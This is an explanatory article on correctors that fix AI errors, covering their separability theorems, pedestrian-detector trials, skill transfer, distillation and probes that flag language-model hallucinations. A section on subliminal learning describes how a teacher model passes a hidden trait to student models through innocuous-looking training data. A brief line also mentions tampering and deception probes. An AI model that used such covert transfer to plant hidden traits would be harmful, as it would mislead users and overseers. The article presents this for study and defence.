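The limit for the ball comes from earlier work in 2018, and the 2020 paper proves that it is optimal. It is about 60 million times the preprint's limit of 2.7 million. For a 500-dimensional cube, when the points have independent coordinates and the greatest possible spread, the group's 2017 theorem covered only 141 points, while a new one covers 48 million.

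The limit depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. In 100 dimensions, the limit for the ball is almost a billion times the limit for the exponential distribution, which has more points far from the centre. An engineer who knows only the number of dimensions therefore cannot tell how many points are safe.

Grechuk and colleagues also confirmed that the √n in the log-concave result cannot be improved for the family as a whole, and that the result for randomly pushed points needs very high dimensions. For 100,000 points, 1,000 dimensions are enough if the pushes reach half the ball's radius, but about 20,000 are needed if they reach only a tenth of it. They note that the geometry that makes AI systems easy to correct also makes them vulnerable to tampering.

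A corrector only has to separate the error from the correct answers, which is much easier than separating every point from every other. In one of Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin's examples, with 100 dimensions and α = 0.8, the data can be up to 3 trillion times as dense in places as they would be if spread evenly through the ball. The theorem guarantees that every point can be separated from the rest for only about 910 points. But a single random error can be separated, with 99% probability, from any set of up to 828,180 correct answers. Those answers can lie anywhere in the ball, even in tight clusters, because only the error has to be random.

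### Catching the next error

These theorems concern an error that someone has already found. The operator of a pedestrian detector will also want to know whether the corrector can catch new errors, such as another lamp post mistaken for a person. In 2016 Gorban and colleagues required the parts of a corrector to "be able to generalize", but the four requirements of 2018 do not include this. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, from 2021, defines generalisation for a corrector as the ability to recognise errors it has not seen before.

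In the ball model, a fresh random input falls beyond a hyperplane at distance r with probability at most 0.5ρⁿ. With n = 100 and r = 0.75, this bound is about 6 in 10¹⁹. At that rate, a camera that records two million frames a day would set off the corrector by accident about once in two billion years. The corrector therefore almost never disturbs correct answers, but the same bound applies to new errors, so it will also miss practically every one that is unrelated to the old error.

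The corrector can catch errors that are similar enough to the known one, and α sets how similar they must be. For whitened vectors of equal length, it flags an input when the cosine of the angle between the input and the known error is above α. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose that the same lamp post in the next frame has a cosine of 0.95, and a lamp post in another street has 0.5. With α = 0.8, the corrector catches the first and misses the second.

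Lowering α would catch both, but it moves the hyperplane towards the correct answers. For an evenly filled ball in 100 dimensions, the limits Grechuk and colleagues give for separating every point fall from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ at α = 1 to about 2 billion at 0.8, 19,500 at 0.6 and 400 at 0.5. A lower α therefore recognises more new errors but weakens the guarantee for the answers that were already right.

The authors reply that real errors come in clusters rather than at random. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* already advises engineers whose data have clear clusters to find them first, assign each new input to one, and apply Fisher's discriminant separately within each. The 2021 paper develops this into a *multi-corrector*, in which a dispatcher groups the known errors into clusters and sends each new decision to the corrector for the most suitable cluster. The dispatcher revises the clusters as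 people or other systems report more errors.

*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* replaces single points with *granules*, small balls or ellipsoids that each contain a whole cluster. If a hyperplane separates an entire granule, the corrector will catch every error inside it, including ones nobody has seen yet. Separating granules takes many more dimensions than separating points. In one example, with granules a tenth of the ball's radius and α = 0.9, a granule is guaranteed to be separable from 30 others in 50 dimensions and from about 92,600 in 100 dimensions. With single points instead, the 100-dimensional limit would be about 9 × 10¹⁸.

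The 2021 work moves the assumption of regular distribution from the data points to the granules, whose centres must still be random and fairly spread out, although Gorban and colleagues present it as giving up the assumption. A granule's shape can also matter, because a long one that points towards the centre of the data may be impossible to separate even from that centre.

The theorems also treat the contents of the granules as given. If lamp posts and thin pedestrians at dusk share a granule, a corrector that removes all the lamp posts will remove the pedestrians too. Whether this happens depends on which features the detector has learned and where its next errors fall, so geometry cannot rule it out.

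## How corrections are tested and passed on, and where they fail

Only tests on real data can show how many real pedestrians a corrector rejects along with false alarms such as lamp posts. Gorban and colleagues ran the main tests in 2016 and revised the paper for a journal in 2019. Their legacy system was VGG-11, an image-recognition network they had trained on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 pictures of other things. When the network reported a pedestrian, they recorded 4,096 signals from one of its last layers, and they identified the false alarms by hand.

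The 4,096 signals varied in far fewer independent directions. Two standard tests gave 13 and 45 as the number worth keeping, which is low for a method that depends on high dimension. Gorban and colleagues kept at least 50.

| Test | False alarms removed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm, without whitening | 1 of 1 | about 2.1% of 114,000 |
| One false alarm, Fisher's discriminant | 1 of 1 | none of 114,000 |
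| 25 false alarms at once, Fisher's discriminant | 25 of 25 | none of 114,000 |
| INRIA video, support vector machine | 31 of 31 | 1 of 490 |
| ETH video, support vector machine | 9 of 9 | 118 of 4,288 |

Whitening made a large difference. Without it, removing a single false alarm also removed about 2,400 correct detections on average. With it, 50 directions were enough to remove one false alarm, but removing 25 at once without losing correct detections took more than 87. The 114,000 correct detections came from the network's own training pictures, all of which it classified correctly, so they were probably easier to protect than detections in new footage would be.

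On the INRIA video, the corrector removed false alarms while losing almost no correct detections, but on the ETH video it lost 13 correct detections for every false alarm it removed. In a car, those lost detections would matter far more than the false alarms removed. Both correctors came from a support vector machine, so these results do not test the one-pass method that the 2018 framework recommends.

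Gorban and colleagues compared Fisher's discriminant with the support vector machine on a third video, filmed in Nottingham, with 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. Fisher's discriminant removed single false alarms without losing any correct detections, but it lost more as they gave it more false alarms to remove. The support vector machine removed 13 false alarms without losing any correct detections, and its losses grew more slowly. The one advantage of Fisher's discriminant was that it removed many more false alarms than those used to build it.

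That is the only evidence in these tests that a corrector can catch new errors, and it is weak because Gorban and colleagues built a new corrector for each video, and neighbouring frames often show the same object. The tests show that one hyperplane can separate the errors in a recording from most of its correct detections, but not how a corrector built in Nottingham would perform in another city or in the rain.

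### Passing a skill to another system

In these tests a person identified the errors. In skill transfer, a stronger AI system does so. Tyukin and colleagues described the procedure in 2017:

1. A teacher and a student process the same inputs, and the teacher's answers serve as labels.
2. The engineer records the student's feature vector wherever the two disagree. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* adds cases in which the student agrees but with too little confidence.
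3. The engineer whitens the vectors and groups the disagreements into clusters.
4. Each cluster gets a corrector. If a corrector also flags correct answers, a second hyperplane can spare them.
5. The engineer attaches the correctors to the student, whose decision changes whenever one of them flags an input.

The correctors don't change the student AI's own parameters, so removing them restores its old behaviour without a backup copy. With 2,000 dimensions and 100,000 correct answers, the guarantee that one hyperplane can separate the errors from the correct answers weakens sharply beyond nine unrelated errors, which is why the framework groups errors into clusters.

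The 2017 experiment imitated a cheap street camera that learns from a server. The teacher was ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, and the student was a linear classifier with 2,016 parameters that used the directions of edges in the picture. ResNet-18 took a hundredth of a second to classify one patch of a frame. Each frame contained 400,000 patches, so classifying them all would have taken over an hour. The teacher therefore checked only patches that the student had accepted or nearly accepted, so it would not have checked a patch showing a pedestrian if the student had firmly rejected it.

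The correctors considerably improved the balance between pedestrians found and false alarms on both test videos, ETH and Nottingham. But the correctors that recovered missed pedestrians also added false alarms at some settings. Tyukin and colleagues inspected these false alarms by hand and found that every one came from a mistake by the teacher. Some showed objects that looked like people, and others people at the wrong size.

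In the journal version of 2018, Tyukin and colleagues used a smaller teacher, SqueezeNet, with about 725,000 parameters, and only the Nottingham video. They split the student's detections at random ten times, building correctors from nine tenths of the false alarms and holding back the rest. Preparing the data took 23.5 seconds on a laptop, and building the correctors took at most 24 milliseconds. (Retraining this student would have taken only a few minutes, so the saving matters more for larger systems.)

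The correctors removed almost all the false alarms used to build them. Precision, the share of reported pedestrians that were real, improved only slightly on the tenth of detections held back for testing. Even this test was fairly easy, because the held-back detections came from the same video and probably included near-copies of the others.

The 2018 experiment also could not have exposed the problem found in 2017. Tyukin and colleagues scored the student against the teacher's labels, so a copied mistake counted as a correct answer. They knew the teacher had produced a few dozen false alarms, but considered these negligible beside roughly 2,000 correct detections and 800 false alarms by the student. That may be reasonable in a demonstration, but an operator also needs the detections to match what is in the street.

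A smaller trial shows how much a corrector's results depend on its threshold. Tyukin and colleagues built a corrector from a single example, a pedestrian whom the student had narrowly failed to detect, and applied it to 717 borderline patches. The teacher had labelled 307 of these as pedestrians and 410 as other things.

| Threshold | Pedestrians recovered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 137 | 169 |
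| 0.15 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

The corrector made no mistakes at the strictest setting, but it recovered only one missed pedestrian. At the loosest setting, it recovered nearly half of the missed pedestrians but produced more false alarms than recoveries. One example is evidently not enough to train a simple student system to recognize missed pedestrians.

### Absorbing the correctors

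The separation theorems depend on the regularity of an expert's data, which decreases as corrections accumulate. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* gives this as the main reason for interiorisation, in which the expert with its correctors serves as teacher to the same expert without them. The student trains on real data and randomly generated samples until it has absorbed the corrections, provided it has enough capacity. Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin expect this to be much simpler than the original training, but they do not test it.

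The random samples could help the student keep its old skills, but they would hardly ever include examples of corrections, because a corrector in high dimensions almost never flags a random input. To teach the student the corrections, the engineer needs the original errors or realistic imitations of them.

Interiorisation is a form of *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Research on distillation suggests that the engineer should retest every known error before discarding the correctors. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never matched their teachers on every answer, even when both had the same design. Even a perfect match would leave the student with exactly the teacher's remaining error, as *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows mathematically.

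Distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher, can still remove many more mistakes than it adds. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found this in models that classify sprays of particles from collisions, although the students did inherit some mistakes from their own teachers. Distillation did harm on cases where a student trained alone would have done better than the teacher.

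### Traits that pass unnoticed

A student can also learn things that its training data do not appear to contain, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a simple case with handwritten digits. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to classify digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. Although its training included no digits or labels, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

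This works because all the outputs depend on the same internal layers. When training moves the student's spare outputs towards the teacher's, it also shifts those layers slightly in the direction that digit reading requires. This shift was tiny, but when Kitkana and Arora removed it at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain that noise works better than real pictures in this setting because it exercises all of the internal directions, while real pictures exercise only some. They also found that the effect required teacher and student to start from the same weights.

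A shared start helps language models pass on traits but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a preference for a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained students on the numbers. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than every student in a comparison group did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

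Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that it is typically absent when all the weights are trained but can become strong when engineers restrict how the model may change. Engineers might well add such a restriction to protect an expert's old skills during interiorisation.

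Interiorisation therefore has two of the ingredients, a shared start and random inputs, but it lacks the most important one, a hidden trait in the teacher's network that the student does not already have. The student begins as an exact copy of that network, and only the correctors make teacher and student different. The danger is greater if an engineer restarts from an older version of the expert, or uses one expert to retrain another that descends from the same model. In those cases, checking that the training samples look harmless isn't enough, and the engineer should also compare the student's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the correction before and after training.

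Skill transfer by correctors avoids this route because it does not change the student's weights. It can still pass on the teacher's ordinary mistakes, as the 2017 experiment showed.

### Withholding an answer

By 2024 Tyukin and colleagues had changed the corrector to reject a suspicious answer instead of replacing it, so that the system abstains or passes the case to a person or another model. The new guarantees also hold in any number of dimensions.

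An engineer builds a separate corrector for each label the classifier can give. The engineer first collects labelled cases in which the classifier gave that label, some rightly and some wrongly, and reduces each case to a single score. The threshold goes at the point where a chosen share Δ of the known errors score at or below it, and the corrector rejects every new answer in that range. With M known errors, the probability of rejecting a new error is at least

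(Δ − ε) × (1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ, and the engineer can use whichever ε gives the highest value. The formula allows for the possibility that the known errors are not quite typical, and that allowance shrinks as M grows. With 45 known errors and Δ = 0.78, the corrector should reject at least 54% of new errors. With 1,562 and Δ = 0.96, it should reject at least 91%. A similar formula limits the share of correct answers that it rejects.

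Tyukin and colleagues tried this on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a network had to assign to one of five vessel forms. Training data were scarce, and the network's scores for the five forms imply that it classified only about 370 of 887 test images (42%) correctly. With the correctors, it gave 108 right answers and 49 wrong ones and withheld answers for the other 730 images. Accuracy on the answered images rose to 69%, but the correctors had withheld about 70% of the right answers along with 90% of the wrong ones. An archaeologist with time to examine the unanswered images might find this useful, but a pedestrian detector that abstained so often would not be useful.

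For two of the five forms, the correctors accepted more errors than the guarantee allows: 7 of 12 (58%) against a limit of 39%, and 11 of 15 (73%) against a limit of 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers. Chance could easily explain the first result, but the second would occur only about 3% of the time if the limit held. Another possible cause is that they used the same data to design the score and set the threshold, although the theorem requires separate data. They acknowledge this and attribute it to a shortage of labelled images.

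The guarantee assumes that new cases come independently from the same distribution as the old ones. The 2018 theorems had relaxed this assumption but needed high dimension. The redesign restores the assumption and no longer needs high dimension, which was sensible for the pottery because 14 directions accounted for 99.87% of the variation in the network's 512 signals. The assumption is a serious limitation for a street camera, since the guarantee doesn't hold when conditions change, and Tyukin and colleagues list changing conditions among the causes of AI errors.

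### Detecting a language model's errors

Researchers now use much the same geometry on large language models. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations while it answers a question, and flags the answer as probably false if the sum is high. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested probes on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and scored each probe by the chance that it gives a random wrong answer a higher sum than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probes all scored at least 0.997 on one set of questions, HaluEval-QA, and 0.904 to 0.925 on the hardest set, TruthfulQA. Small neural networks scored at most 0.01 higher than the linear probes, so a single hyperplane captured nearly all of the signal that the networks could find.

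A corrector that changes answers must find the right answer as well as detect the error. This is easy for a pedestrian detector, which has only two possible answers, so if "person" is wrong, the other must be right. It is harder when a language model names the wrong city, because there are thousands of others to choose from. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to repair false answers by pushing the activations along the direction that a probe had found. This failed in all seven models they tested, although the probes detected errors better than chance in the larger ones. The 2024 design, which only withholds answers, therefore suits language models better than the 2018 design, which changes them.

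Roy and colleagues also found that a probe may be unnecessary. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's output confidence was a better guide to errors than the probe. The largest gap was 0.157 on the same scale, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

Unfamiliar inputs remain the hard part, as they were for the street videos. The scores of 0.997 and 0.904 come from different sets of questions, and success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on another. An engineer also has to choose which layer to read, and each published score is for the best layer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats generalizing to unfamiliar inputs, for probes that detect deception, as a matter of choosing which directions in the activations a probe should use. Until an operator has tested a probe on the kind of question users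 ask, its benchmark score is best read as an upper estimate.

### Signs that a corrector is failing

- Correct answers disappear. Counting false alarms will not reveal this, so someone has to check a sample of the decisions that the corrector changed or withheld.
- Old errors return after a change of season, camera or street. The corrector flags fewer inputs than before, while outside checks find more errors.
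- The student agrees with its teacher more often but does no better on labels supplied by people. It is then probably copying the teacher's mistakes.
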